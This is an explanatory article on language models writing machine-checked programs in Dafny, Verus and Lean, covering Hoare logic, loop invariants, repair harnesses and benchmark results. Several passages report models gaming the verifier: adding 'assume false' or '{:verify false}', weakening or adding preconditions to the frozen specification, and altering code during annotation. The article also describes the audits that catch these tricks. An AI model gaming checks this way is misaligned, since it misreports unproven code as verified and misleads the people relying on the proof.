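# Verified code generation in Dafny, Verus and Lean and its dependence on general coding models

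## What Dafny, Verus and Lean check, and what a model has to write

Verified code generation means producing a program together with a machine-checked proof that the program meets a formal specification. Programmers usually test code by running it on selected inputs and comparing the results with what they expected, whereas a proof covers every input the specification allows. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model trained to pass tests can still write code that is wrong on inputs the tests leave out.

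Researchers have therefore asked language models to write the proof as well as the program, which several papers call "vericoding". Three systems recur in this work. Dafny is a programming language designed for verification from the start. Verus, introduced by Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2023) in *Verus*, is a verifier for programs in Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software. Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. According to the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Lean is related to the older Coq (now called Rocq) and Isabelle, and Dafny and Verus are related to F\*. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, test models on the same problems in all three systems. They also ask whether models get better at vericoding through specialized training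 on proofs and verified programs or through general reasoning and coding ability, which the field has not settled.

### The three parts of a verified program

The specification is a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. It consists mainly of preconditions, which must hold before the program runs, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. The implementation is the code that a computer executes. Proof annotations are the loop invariants, assertions, termination measures and lemma calls that help a verifier complete the proof without changing what the program does.

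*Getting Started with Dafny*, the official guide, illustrates preconditions and postconditions with a method that takes two integers x and y and returns x + y as `more` and x − y as `less`. Dafny rejects the method when it has the postcondition `less < x < more`, because y might be zero or negative. If the precondition `0 < y` is added, Dafny can prove the postcondition, but any code that calls the method must prove that the y it passes is positive.

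Dafny checks each method separately, which keeps checking fast but means that a caller's proof can use only the called method's contract. Suppose a method `Abs` correctly computes the absolute value of a number, but its only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. A caller that asserts `Abs(3) == 3` will fail verification, because a method that always returned 0 would also satisfy that postcondition. Fixing this requires a stronger specification, and whoever writes the specification has to notice that it is too weak.

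### From Hoare triples to proof obligations

The theory behind Dafny and Verus goes back to 1969, when C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed rules for deducing a program's properties from its text. The central notation is now usually written {P} C {Q}. It means that if the condition P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. (Hoare himself put the braces around the program.)

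The rule for assignment is that for Q to hold after `x := f`, Q with f substituted for x must hold before. For example, if `n <= 10` is to be true after `n := n + 1`, then `n + 1 <= 10` must be true before. A verifier applies such rules backwards from the postcondition, statement by statement, to find the weakest precondition, which is the least that must hold at the start for the postcondition to hold at the end. It must then be proved that the stated precondition implies the weakest precondition. This implication, called a proof obligation or verification condition, is a purely logical statement that contains no program code.

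Loops get in the way of this, because nobody can say in advance how many times a loop will run. Hoare's answer was a rule that reasons about one pass and covers any number of them. In the notation that University of Maryland course notes use for Dafny, with I for the condition that every pass preserves, it reads:

```
       {I && B} C {I}
--------------------------------
{I} while B { C } {I && !B}
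```

I is the loop invariant. If I holds before the loop starts, and the body C preserves it whenever the loop condition B is true, then I still holds and B is false when the loop ends.

Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, counting the subtractions in q and keeping the remainder in r. The invariant is x = r + y × q, and the proof takes twelve lines. The proof doesn't exclude y = 0, for which the loop never ends. The triple is still true in that case because it describes only runs that finish. Hoare acknowledged this gap, which Dafny closes by also proving that the loop terminates. To do so, Dafny needs a quantity that gets smaller with every pass and has a lower bound. It guesses this quantity for simple loops, and the writer supplies it for harder ones.

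*Using Dafny, an Automatic Program Verifier*, by Herbert, Leino and Quaresma, describes how Dafny translates a program into an intermediate language called Boogie. The Boogie tool then generates proof obligations and sends them to the SMT solver Z3. Verus also uses weakest preconditions and Z3. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver checks automatically whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects can be satisfied. To prove that some assumptions imply a conclusion, it looks for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If no such values exist, the obligation holds. Ma and colleagues sort the obligations into five kinds: postconditions, preconditions at each call, safety conditions such as staying within an array, loop invariants, and termination.

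No solver can settle every formula. Herbert and colleagues give a method that returns true unless its three inputs are positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³. No such numbers exist, so the method always returns true, but this is a case of Fermat's last theorem, and Dafny cannot confirm the postcondition. Most failures have simpler causes. The Dafny project's blog (June 2025) lists three: the specification is wrong, the implementation is wrong, or both are right and the verifier needs more annotations. Its example is a loop that finds the integer square root r of N by counting upwards. The code is correct, but Dafny rejects it until someone adds the invariant `r*r <= N`.

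### A linear search, proved step by step

This array search is small enough to follow in full. It returns the position of the first element equal to `key`, or the length of the array if there is none. It closely follows an example that Ma and colleagues use to illustrate their tasks.

```dafny
method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (n: int)
  ensures 0 <= n <= a.Length                          // range
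  ensures n < a.Length ==> a[n] == key                // match
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] != key      // no earlier match
{
  n := 0;
  while n < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= n <= a.Length                      // range
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] != key  // no earlier match
  {
    if a[n] == key { return; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with `ensures` are the specification, `==>` stands for "implies", and the two `invariant` lines are the proof annotations. Everything else is ordinary code. The "range" postcondition requires the result to be a position in the array or the one just past its end. The "match" postcondition requires that if the result is inside the array, the key is at that position. The "no earlier match" postcondition requires that the key does not appear before the result.

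On entry to the loop, n is 0, so the range invariant becomes 0 ≤ 0 ≤ `a.Length`, which holds because no array has negative length. The other invariant holds vacuously because no k satisfies 0 ≤ k < 0.

For one iteration the verifier may take both invariants and the loop condition `n < a.Length` as given. It must first show that reading `a[n]` is safe, and 0 ≤ n < `a.Length` follows directly. Then the code branches. If `a[n]` equals the key, the method returns on the spot, and all three postconditions have to hold there: range and "no earlier match" are the invariants themselves, and the test has just established "match". If `a[n]` differs from the key, n goes up by one and both invariants must hold for the new value. Range survives because n was strictly less than the length. For "no earlier match", the assignment rule puts n + 1 in place of n, which gives this obligation:

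```
     0 <= n < a.Length
 and (for every k with 0 <= k < n, a[k] != key)
 and a[n] != key
implies
     for every k with 0 <= k < n + 1, a[k] != key
```

A counterexample would need some k below n + 1 with `a[k]` equal to the key. The old invariant rules out any k less than n, and the test rules out k equal to n. The solver therefore finds no counterexample, which proves the obligation.

When the loop exits, its condition is false, so n is at least `a.Length`, and by the range invariant it must equal `a.Length`. The range postcondition follows, and "match" holds vacuously because n is not less than the length. "No earlier match" follows directly from its invariant, which now covers the whole array. The loop terminates because `a.Length - n` decreases by one with each pass and cannot go below zero.

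For the array [4, 7, 9] and the key 7, the code compares 4 with 7 at n = 0 and moves on. At n = 1 the invariant is just that 4 is not 7. The code then finds 7 and returns 1 without looking at the 9. The result lies between 0 and 3, `a[1]` is 7, and `a[0]` is not. A search for 5 would reach the end of the array without a match and return 3.

If the "no earlier match" invariant is deleted and nothing else changes, the program behaves exactly as before on every input, but Dafny rejects it. Dafny can still prove the range and "match" postconditions. It can't prove the "no earlier match" postcondition because, as Herbert and colleagues explain, a loop invariant is all that the verifier carries from one pass to the next about the variables the loop changes. At the loop's exit, the only remaining facts are that n lies between 0 and the length and that n is not less than the length. These facts are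 consistent with the array [4, 7, 9], the key 7 and n = 3, a state in which the search has passed the 7 without returning. No run of the program reaches that state, but ruling it out requires the deleted invariant. The early return fails in the same way, because nothing now excludes the array [7, 7, 9] with n = 1. The solver is right to reject the implication it received, which is logically false even though the claim about the program is true.

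Deleting the range invariant instead causes a different error. The remaining invariant refers to `a[k]` for every k below n, and without an upper bound on n, some of those positions might lie outside the array. Dafny's guide shows both errors in turn, using a variant that returns −1 for a missing key.

Loop invariants like these are the main thing a model has to invent, because the executable code doesn't include them. They have to be strong enough to prove the postcondition but weak enough that every pass through the loop preserves them.

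### What Verus adds for Rust

Verus applies the same method to Rust, which people use for its speed and control over memory. This adds some obligations and removes others.

Verus code has three modes. The compiler turns executable code into a program. Specification code consists of pure mathematical functions, and proof code contains lemmas and their proofs. Specification and proof code are together called ghost code, which Verus checks and then erases before compilation, so it adds no runtime overhead. Recursive ghost functions must provably terminate, because a lemma that could call itself forever would be circular reasoning.

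Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, but Rust's `u64` holds only 64 bits, so a programmer using Verus must prove that sums do not overflow. Lattuada and colleagues illustrate this with a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. Its precondition requires the nth number to fit into 64 bits, but the proof must also show that each intermediate sum in the loop fits. They all fit because the sequence never decreases, but proving this requires induction, which the solver cannot do unaided. The programmer therefore writes the induction as a recursive lemma and calls it from within the loop. The linear search above is easier because n is less than the array's length when the code adds one, so the result cannot exceed a number that already fits.

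Ownership makes proofs shorter. In Dafny two names can refer to the same object, and Herbert and colleagues show what follows with a method that swaps the contents of two cells by adding and subtracting. When both names refer to one cell, the contents end up as 0. Dafny finds the problem, and the programmer then has to add a precondition that the cells are distinct, or change the postcondition or the code. Rust's compiler already enforces a rule that covers this case: a mutable reference to a piece of data excludes every other usable reference to it. Verus trusts the compiler's borrow checker on the point and hands the solver plain values in place of memory addresses, which leaves the solver with much less to reason about. (The swap would still need attention in Verus, because the addition can overflow.)

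A model has to write more in Verus than in Dafny. Zhao and colleagues give a linear search over a sorted array in all three languages. Their Dafny version has three loop invariants, while the Verus version has six, plus a termination measure and explicit conversions from Rust's machine integers to mathematical ones. A missing conversion is enough to make verification fail even when the reasoning is sound.

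### The same search in Lean

Zhao and colleagues use Lean without an SMT solver. The specification is a theorem about the program, and the writer proves it with tactics, commands that each transform the current goal into simpler goals until none are left. The tactics build a complete proof object, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of it. If a mistaken tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. In Dafny and Verus, a sound result depends on the solver, which is a far larger program than the kernel. The solver is therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a passed check to guarantee that the program meets its specification.

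Lean programs typically use recursion where Dafny uses a loop. Here is the search over a list, with a proof of the "no earlier match" property:

```lean
def search (key : Int) : List Int → Nat
  | []      => 0
  | x :: xs => if x = key then 0 else search key xs + 1

theorem no_earlier_match (key : Int) (l : List Int) :
    ∀ k, k < search key l → l[k]? ≠ some key := by
  induction l with
  | nil => intro k h; simp [search] at h
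  | cons x xs ih =>
    intro k h
    by_cases hx : x = key
    · simp [search, hx] at h
    · cases k with
      | zero => simpa using hx
      | succ j =>
        simp [search, hx] at h
        simpa using ih j h
```

The function returns 0 for an empty list. Otherwise it compares the first element x with the key and, if they differ, searches the rest and adds one to the result. On [4, 7, 9] with key 7, it skips the 4, finds the 7 at the front of the rest, and returns 0 + 1.

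The proof is by induction on the list. For the empty list the result is 0, and no position k is smaller than 0. For a list that starts with x, the induction hypothesis (`ih` in the script) is that the property holds for the rest of the list. If x is the key, the result is 0 and there is again nothing to prove. If x is not the key, position 0 does not hold the key, and any later position j + 1 corresponds to position j in the rest of the list, where the induction hypothesis applies. The tactic `simp` does the small steps by unfolding definitions and applying facts from Lean's library.

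The induction hypothesis plays the role that the deleted invariant played in Dafny. In Dafny the writer states the invariant and the solver proves it, but in Lean the writer also has to split the cases, name the facts and choose a tactic to close each goal. Zhao and colleagues' alternative version makes the invariants arguments of the recursive function, so each call must include a proof that every element before the new position is smaller than the target. The function then returns its answer together with a proof that the answer is correct.

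### Three tasks for a model

Researchers give models three tasks that can be called "writing verified code", and these involve quite different amounts of work because the model receives different things at the start.

The narrowest task is adding annotations to finished code. The model gets the specification and a correct implementation, and it writes the invariants, assertions and other proof annotations. In the search example, it would see everything except the two `invariant` lines. Ma and colleagues call this annotation repair and build 782 instances of it from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people. When the dafny-annotator project, described on the Dafny blog, stripped the annotations from 326 held-out DafnyBench programs, only 83 stopped verifying. Z3 could verify the other 243 without them. A success rate on this task therefore depends heavily on whether such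 programs are counted.

A model can also receive only the specification and have to write both the implementation and its proof, which is the usual sense of verified code generation. Ma and colleagues' code generation task and all 77 algorithms in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark have this form. The model must return the specification unchanged, since it could otherwise make the proof easy by weakening the specification. Ma and colleagues report a median specification length of 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on real changes to Python projects. They also find untuned models far weaker at proofs than at code, so a failure on this task does not show whether the model lacked coding or proof skill, which is one reason to keep the annotation task separate.

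The broadest task starts from a description in ordinary language. The model has to turn, say, "find the first 7 in this list" into postconditions before it writes the implementation and proof. Zhao and colleagues name CLEVER and Verina, two Lean benchmarks, as studies of this end-to-end setting. Their own benchmark always pairs the description with a finished formal specification. When the model writes the specification, the verifier can still check that the program meets it, but not that it matches what the person wanted. If the specification omitted "no earlier match", a program that returned the last 7 would pass.

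### The cost of proof by hand

Leino noted in *Dafny* (2010) that people had traditionally done full verification with pen and paper or an interactive proof assistant, and that SMT solvers were only then starting to take over some of the work.

The standard measure of that effort is seL4, an operating system kernel whose proof in Isabelle dates from 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, converts this to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. Some accounts give 25 person-years, which is the figure from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, for the whole project, including design, documentation, implementation, and a lot of new research and tools. The group also reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, which makes the ratio nearly 27 lines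 of proof per line of code covered. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

Proofs stayed rare because they took so much work. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people know how to write such proofs, and he argues that for most systems the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of proving them absent. His figures describe work without language models. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* is a first-hand account by a developer of CertiRocq, another verified compiler. The developer had once set aside a proof about the compiler as too long and complex. In February 2026, an AI coding agent wrote that proof, about 7,800 lines of Rocq, in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand.

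## How a system writes, checks and repairs a verified program

A model that writes verified code usually works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, feedback, memory and a limited number of attempts. The harness gives the model a specification it may not change. The model drafts the code and annotations, and the verifier reports which proof obligations failed and where. The model then revises its draft until the program verifies or the attempts run out. A program that verifies must still pass a final check for cheating.

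### What an error message gives the model

*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) uses a binary search over a sorted array as an example. The code keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, and repeatedly compares the target x with the element at the midpoint, `mid`. If the code returns −1, the specification requires that x is not in the array.

One version has no loop invariants, and Dafny reports two errors. The first, `(20,11): Error: index out of range`, refers to `a[mid]` at line 20, column 11. The second, `(30,4): Error: a postcondition could not be proved on this return path`, refers to the final `return -1`. A further note gives the postcondition's position.

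The code is correct, so neither line needs changing. Both errors occur because the loop has no invariants, which the model has to work out because the messages don't mention the loop. Without invariants, Dafny can assume only that `low <= high` inside the loop, so the midpoint could lie anywhere. After the loop it can assume only that `low > high`, which implies nothing about x. The version that passes has two invariants. One is `0 <= low <= high + 1 <= a.Length`, which keeps the midpoint inside the array. The other is that x is neither before `low` nor after `high`. When the loop ends, those two regions cover the whole array, so x is absent.

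Verus can be less informative. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) describes a case where it reports only that an assertion failed. The program moves numbers from a list called `shrink` to one called `grow`, and the assertion states that their combined length stays the same. The assertion should come after the program adds a number to `grow`, but it comes earlier, just after the program removes one from `shrink`. A counterexample that starts with three numbers in `shrink` and none in `grow` exposes the mistake, because the combined length is two when the assertion is checked. *ExVerus* (2026) also puts counterexamples into its repair prompts, with advice for each type of error, such as adding bounds where arithmetic might overflow.

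The solver sometimes fails even when the reasoning is complete. According to *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025), Dafny users often have to assert facts that look trivial. For example, Dafny may need an explicit assertion that no element of a subset lies outside the larger set before it can compare their sizes.

### The final check

Loughridge and colleagues also show the binary search with `assume false` as its first statement and no invariants. Dafny reports three items verified and no errors, as it does for the real proof, because anything follows from a false assumption. Marking the method `{:verify false}`, which switches off its verification, produces the same report.

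The harness therefore has to check for such tricks itself. Ma and colleagues' audit extracts the specification from each submission and requires it to match the original exactly. It also rejects unproved assumptions, axioms and instructions to skip part of the program. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the model returns only the sections it is allowed to write, so it has less opportunity to alter the rest.

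Instructions in the prompt are not enough to stop a model from changing the specification. Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, told their model not to do so while it repaired proofs in Why3, another verifier that relies on SMT solvers. They then used GPT-5.5 to audit the 292 resulting programs and found one to which their model had added preconditions.

### Two runs over several rounds

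In one run from the logs that Ma and colleagues published, the model reached a proof by following the verifier's error messages. The program, based on a change to a web framework, returns the items of a collection in reverse order. The verifier, Nagini, checks Python programs and requires proof that a program may access the memory it uses. The model first ran Nagini on the unchanged program and learned that the loop lacked permission to read the input list. It added that permission and an invariant that the output so far is the reverse of the elements already visited. Nagini next reported a problem with permission for the output list, and then an index that might be out of range. The model added what was missing each time, and the third submission verified.

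In another run, the model had to sort a multiset, a collection in which values may repeat. Its loop repeatedly took the smallest remaining element and appended it to the output. One early error was a genuine bug, because a test method could try to take the minimum of an empty multiset. The specification was frozen, so the model could not add a precondition and instead handled the empty case in the method's body.

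Dafny still could not prove one invariant, that the output is sorted. A sorted output can become unsorted on the next pass of the loop. For example, if the output is [5] and a 3 remains, appending the 3 gives [5, 3]. To rule this out, the loop also needs an invariant that no element in the output exceeds any element still remaining. The model added this invariant, which is mathematically sufficient, but Dafny still rejected the proof. Dafny probably needed an annotation connecting the new invariant, which is about the values in the output, to sortedness, which is about their positions. The model rewrote the program repeatedly, but all five submissions failed on the sortedness invariant, and the model ran out of context.

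### Independent attempts and repair

Instead of repairing a failed draft, a harness can discard it and ask for a fresh one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% after ten attempts and 88% after twenty. The verifier makes repeated attempts practical because nobody has to read the failed programs to find one that works.

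The formula applies to a single problem, and putting a benchmark's average success rate into it gives too high an answer. Suppose a model solves half the problems with probability 0.2 per attempt and never solves the rest. Its average is still 0.1, but ten attempts per problem solve only 45% of the problems. Yu and Martins' data show the same effect. For each of 73 tasks, they generated four programs, one for each combination of arrays or lists with recursion or loops. The four kinds verified on 48%, 48%, 55% and 60% of tasks. If their failures had been independent, at least one program would have verified on about 95% of tasks, but only 67% of tasks had one that did, because all four kinds tended to fail on the same tasks.

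In repair, the probability of success changes from round to round. If pᵢ is the probability that round i succeeds after all earlier rounds have failed, the overall probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). Five independent attempts, each with a probability of 0.1, give 41%. If repair also starts at 0.1 but the error messages raise each later round to 0.3, five rounds give 78%. If the model instead keeps patching an unpromising draft and later rounds fall to 0.02, five rounds give only 17%.

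Repair helps some models more than others. In 2024, Loughridge and colleagues found that the best models annotated about 54% of programs correctly on the first try and levelled off near 65% by the fifth, even though they saw Dafny's error messages. More recently, Zhao and colleagues found that repair nearly tripled Gemini-3 Flash's success rate in Dafny but gave GPT-OSS-120B no advantage over generating fresh samples with the same budget.

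The harness also affects how useful the errors are. Clover, Laurel and AutoVerus were early systems that paired models with verifiers, and their successors have made the feedback more selective. *VeruSteer* (2026) studies which error to repair next when Verus reports several. *SkillForge* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorts Dafny errors into four categories, each with its own repair step, and returns to the best earlier draft if the number of errors rises for two rounds. With GPT-5.5 and five rounds, it verified 91.6% of 178 programs, compared with 77.5% for step-by-step reasoning followed by ordinary repair. However, SkillForge writes its own specification from a plain-language description, and one of its repair steps may add clauses to it, so its score does not measure success against a frozen specification.

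### Searching through partial programs

*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) checks partial programs, whereas both methods described so far check only complete ones. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of choices and spends more effort on branches that have gone well.

One of their tasks has several parts. The model must define arithmetic expressions, write a function that evaluates them, write an optimizer that removes additions of zero, and prove that the optimizer preserves an expression's value. Each node of the tree is a partial program. The search picks a node, and the model extends it line by line until the verifier can judge the result, which in Dafny means waiting for a complete unit such as a function. If the extension fails, the search discards it and gives the branch a score of −1. If it passes, it becomes a new node with a score of +1.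 To choose where to continue, the search computes for each node

```
average score + c × prior × √(log(visits to parent) / visits to node)
```

The first term favors branches that have verified so far, and the second favors nodes the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between them. Every node also has a "widen" option, with a lower prior, for trying a different continuation from the same point.

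The system can safely discard a partial program that the verifier rejects, because text added later cannot fix the rejected part. However, a program that passes may still contain mistakes. For example, an optimizer that wrongly changes the value of an expression may verify as a function, and the mistake surfaces only when the model tries to prove the lemma about it. The score is therefore an upper bound on how good a partial program is.

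To compare methods fairly, Brandfonbrener and colleagues counted the tokens (chunks of text) the model generated, since one tree search takes far more computation than one sample. They tested a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on nine problems in Dafny and six in Coq. With 5,000 tokens per run, VerMCTS succeeded over 30 percentage points more often than repeated sampling of whole programs. Repair from error messages did worse than sampling. Four problems, one in Dafny and three in Coq, went unsolved by every method within the token limit. The suite is small and the model is old, so these figures don't show that search would still beat repair with a current model.

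The dafny-annotator tool from the Dafny blog searches for annotations to add to finished code. The model proposes five at a time, without locations. The tool tries each one at every valid place and keeps the first that Dafny can prove, and the process repeats for up to five rounds. The model therefore doesn't have to place annotations, but each one must be provable when it is added. In the linear search from the previous section, the tool would have to find the range invariant before the "no earlier match" invariant, which relies on it.

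### Splitting a proof into lemmas

A model can also break a difficult obligation into lemmas, each with its own proof. The main proof can then use a lemma's conclusion without repeating the reasoning.

The programs that Yu and Martins could not verify show why this helps. After two rounds of repair, 154 of their 292 programs verified, and 62 of the other 138 had just one unproved goal. One of these 62 finds the longest stretch of an array in which the numbers alternately rise and fall. It scans from left to right and records the length of the longest such stretch ending at the current position. When the pattern continues, the program adds one to that length, and the proof must show that no such stretch ending at the new position is longer.

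The missing idea was that removing the last element from an alternating stretch leaves an alternating stretch that ends one position earlier. The previous bound applies to the shorter stretch, so the length of the longer stretch can exceed that bound by at most one. Yu and Martins wrote this argument by hand as helper lemmas, which allowed the last goal to be proved without changing the executable code.

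Sometimes the lemma a proof needs already exists and the model has to find it. This matters especially in Lean, where Zhao and colleagues found that models often cite lemmas that don't exist. A harness can search a library for relevant lemmas and put them in the prompt. It can retrieve general advice about proofs in the same way.

### DafnyPro

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, January 2026) is such a system for the annotation task. It adds three components to a repair loop of ten attempts.

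DafnyPro's first component checks whether the model has changed the program's code. The model returns the whole program, because annotations may belong in many places, so it can also alter the code. In one case, it changed a loop counter's starting value from `a+1` to `a`. The component uses Dafny's parser to strip the annotations from the model's answer and rejects the answer unless the remaining code is identical to the original.

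The second part of DafnyPro removes unnecessary invariants. In one example, the model wrote an invariant claiming that a variable had its final value by the end of a loop, but the program assigned that value after the loop. The invariant was false, and it wasn't needed to prove the postcondition. An ordinary repair loop might make several attempts to fix it. DafnyPro deletes the invariants that the loop does not preserve and runs Dafny again. If the proof still fails, it restores them, since a deleted invariant may have been necessary but slightly wrong.

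The third is a set of eight general hints written by an expert. One explains that `a[..]` and `a[..a.Length]` both contain every element of an array, but Dafny might not use the fact that they are equal until the program asserts it. In a method that checks whether a key occurs exactly once, the invariants were already sufficient, and adding this assertion completed the proof. Other hints cover loops that may never run and recursion on negative numbers. After a failed attempt, the model selects the hints that seem relevant.

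With Claude Sonnet 3.5, DafnyPro verified 86% of the 782 DafnyBench programs, 16 percentage points more than the same model without it. Sonnet 3.7 reached about the same level. The baseline model already received the verifier's errors over repeated attempts, so the gain is in addition to that from ordinary repair. Hints contributed about 10 points and pruning about 3. Nearly 4 points came from fixing the benchmark rather than from DafnyPro itself, because 70 programs didn't compile until damage from the script that originally removed their annotations was corrected.

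Banerjee and colleagues also used the larger models' attempts to train two smaller ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. The 31,000 training examples included failed attempts and explanations of the errors. Inside DafnyPro, the 7B model verified 68% of 197 held-out programs and the 14B model 70%. The 14B result combines two trained versions. The version trained only on correct annotations was better on the first attempt and made the first three attempts. The version also trained on error explanations made the last two. The small models had five attempts and a different test set, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 86%.

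### AxDafny

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, released June 2026) dropped the stored hints and relied on newer general models in a longer loop of up to 20 attempts. One model call proposes a complete file. Fixed checks then look for missing specification clauses and forbidden shortcuts, and Dafny tries to verify the file. A second model call then looks for cheating that the fixed checks miss, such as rewriting a definition in the specification so that it is always true.

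If the file fails, the next prompt includes the whole previous attempt, its feedback and a running summary of lessons from earlier attempts. By contrast, the retry prompts in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* contain only the original problem, the latest failed attempt and its errors.

On DafnyBench, AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 725 of the 782 programs, or 92.7%:

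| Model | One attempt | AxDafny |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 54.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning | 54.1% | 85.3% |

Most of the gain came in the first five rounds. About 27% of DafnyBench programs verify without annotations. Even if all 57 of AxDafny's failures were among the programs that need annotations, it solved about 90% of those. AxDafny uses newer models than DafnyPro, so its lead doesn't show that its harness is better.

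Breen and colleagues also translated 250 competition problems into Dafny with formal specifications. For these, the model had to write the code as well as the proof. AxDafny produced verified solutions to 56.4% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. AxDafny led at every level of difficulty, by 75% to 13% on easy problems, 52% to 14% on medium ones, and 28% to 4% on hard ones.

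Some of this gain would have come from extra attempts alone, and without a baseline of twenty independent attempts, the comparison can't show how much the feedback contributed. The choice of model also mattered. On the 100 easy problems, the same loop verified 86 with GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning and 52 with Claude Opus 4.5.

Breen and colleagues then compiled the verified solutions to Python and ran the competition's original tests, which limit time and memory. Of the 75 solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. Only 6 of the 52 solutions to medium problems passed, and none of the failures at either level was due to a wrong answer.

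A verified program could still fail the runtime tests, because the specifications stated what a program must return but generally set no limit on how long it could take. For example, a small Dafny method in the same paper adds the numbers from 0 to n one at a time, with a proof that the total is n(n + 1)/2. A method that computed the formula directly would satisfy the same postcondition in a single step. When the specification accepts both, a model can choose whichever is easier to prove, even if it is slower. Slow algorithms were not the only cause of the failures, since Dafny's translations of sets and maps can also run more slowly than native Python.

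## Scores in the three languages and why they differ

### DafnyBench since 2024

AxDafny's 92.7% is the latest result on DafnyBench, which tests only annotations. When Loughridge and colleagues released the benchmark in 2024, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, verified 68% of its 782 programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* reports 96% for September 2025, which seems to contradict Breen and colleagues, who in June 2026 gave the best earlier result as 86.2%.

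The 96% is the share of programs that at least one of seven models verified. Each model had ten attempts per program, so a single program could get as many as 70. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, verified 89%. (Some of the others ran on only part of the benchmark, and a limit on output length held GPT-5 down to 72%.)

Banerjee and colleagues got the 86.2% using DafnyPro with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. Breen and colleagues leave the Opus 4.1 result out of their comparison. Including it reduces AxDafny's lead from 6.5 points to 3.5, and AxDafny had twice as many attempts.

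| Date | System | Attempts | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 10 | 68% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 89.2% |
| September 2025 | Any of seven models | 10 each | 96.8% |
| January 2026 | DafnyPro, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10 | 86.2% |
| June 2026 | AxDafny, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 92.7% |

Progress appears slower on the first attempt, from about 54% for the best models of 2024 to 68.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.5 no better than the 2024 models. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but a good part of the rise since 2024 comes from what newer models do after their first draft fails. Scores also depend slightly on what a model is allowed to add. When Breen and colleagues let GPT-5.5 add helper lemmas as well as annotations, its score in AxDafny rose from 88.9% to 92.0%.

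### The vericoding benchmark of 2025

DafnyBench covers only Dafny and doesn't require models to write code. *A benchmark for vericoding* tests whether models can write both a program and its proof from a specification. It contains 12,504 specifications, with 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. About 10,900 passed compilation and quality checks. The main results exclude 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. Models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the verifier's errors after each failure.

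| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Any of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The widely quoted figures of 82%, 44% and 27% therefore count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. Someone using one model would have done much worse, especially in Verus and Lean.

The three columns also cover different problems. Most tasks come from the same eight sources, but a language model translated the specifications between languages, and some became weaker or changed meaning. For HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, a language model produced the Dafny specifications from the Python problems, while the Lean specifications came from CLEVER, a separate benchmark. The nine models together solved 93% of the Dafny versions and 8% of the Lean versions, but these results don't show how much of the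 gap is due to the language.

The mix of tasks also affects the scores. A quarter of the Lean tasks come from the NumPy documentation and use a recent Lean feature for writing Hoare triples. The models solved only 7.6% of these. Without them, Lean's score would be 33% instead of 27%.

Dafny came first on all eight sources, so its lead is unlikely to be an accident of translation. The order of Verus and Lean is less certain, because Lean did better than Verus on two of the smaller sources. One of these had 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, of which the models solved eight in Lean and three in Verus.

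### AlgoVeri: the same contracts in all three

Zhao and colleagues built the AlgoVeri benchmark to remove this problem. It has 77 textbook algorithms, and experts wrote each specification so that its preconditions, postconditions and helper definitions mean the same in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The tasks include heaps, red-black trees, sorting, shortest paths, maximum flow and Gaussian elimination.

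Many of these problems require reasoning about a whole data structure. In a red-black tree, for example, proving that one rotation keeps the elements in order is fairly easy. Proving a full insertion correct is much harder, because the proof must show that every path from root to leaf still contains the same number of black nodes.

For some of the hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues used Lean to prove that each clause of the specification can be satisfied and that dropping any clause would allow unwanted programs to pass. For instance, a sorting specification that doesn't require the output to keep the original elements accepts a program that returns an arbitrary sorted list.

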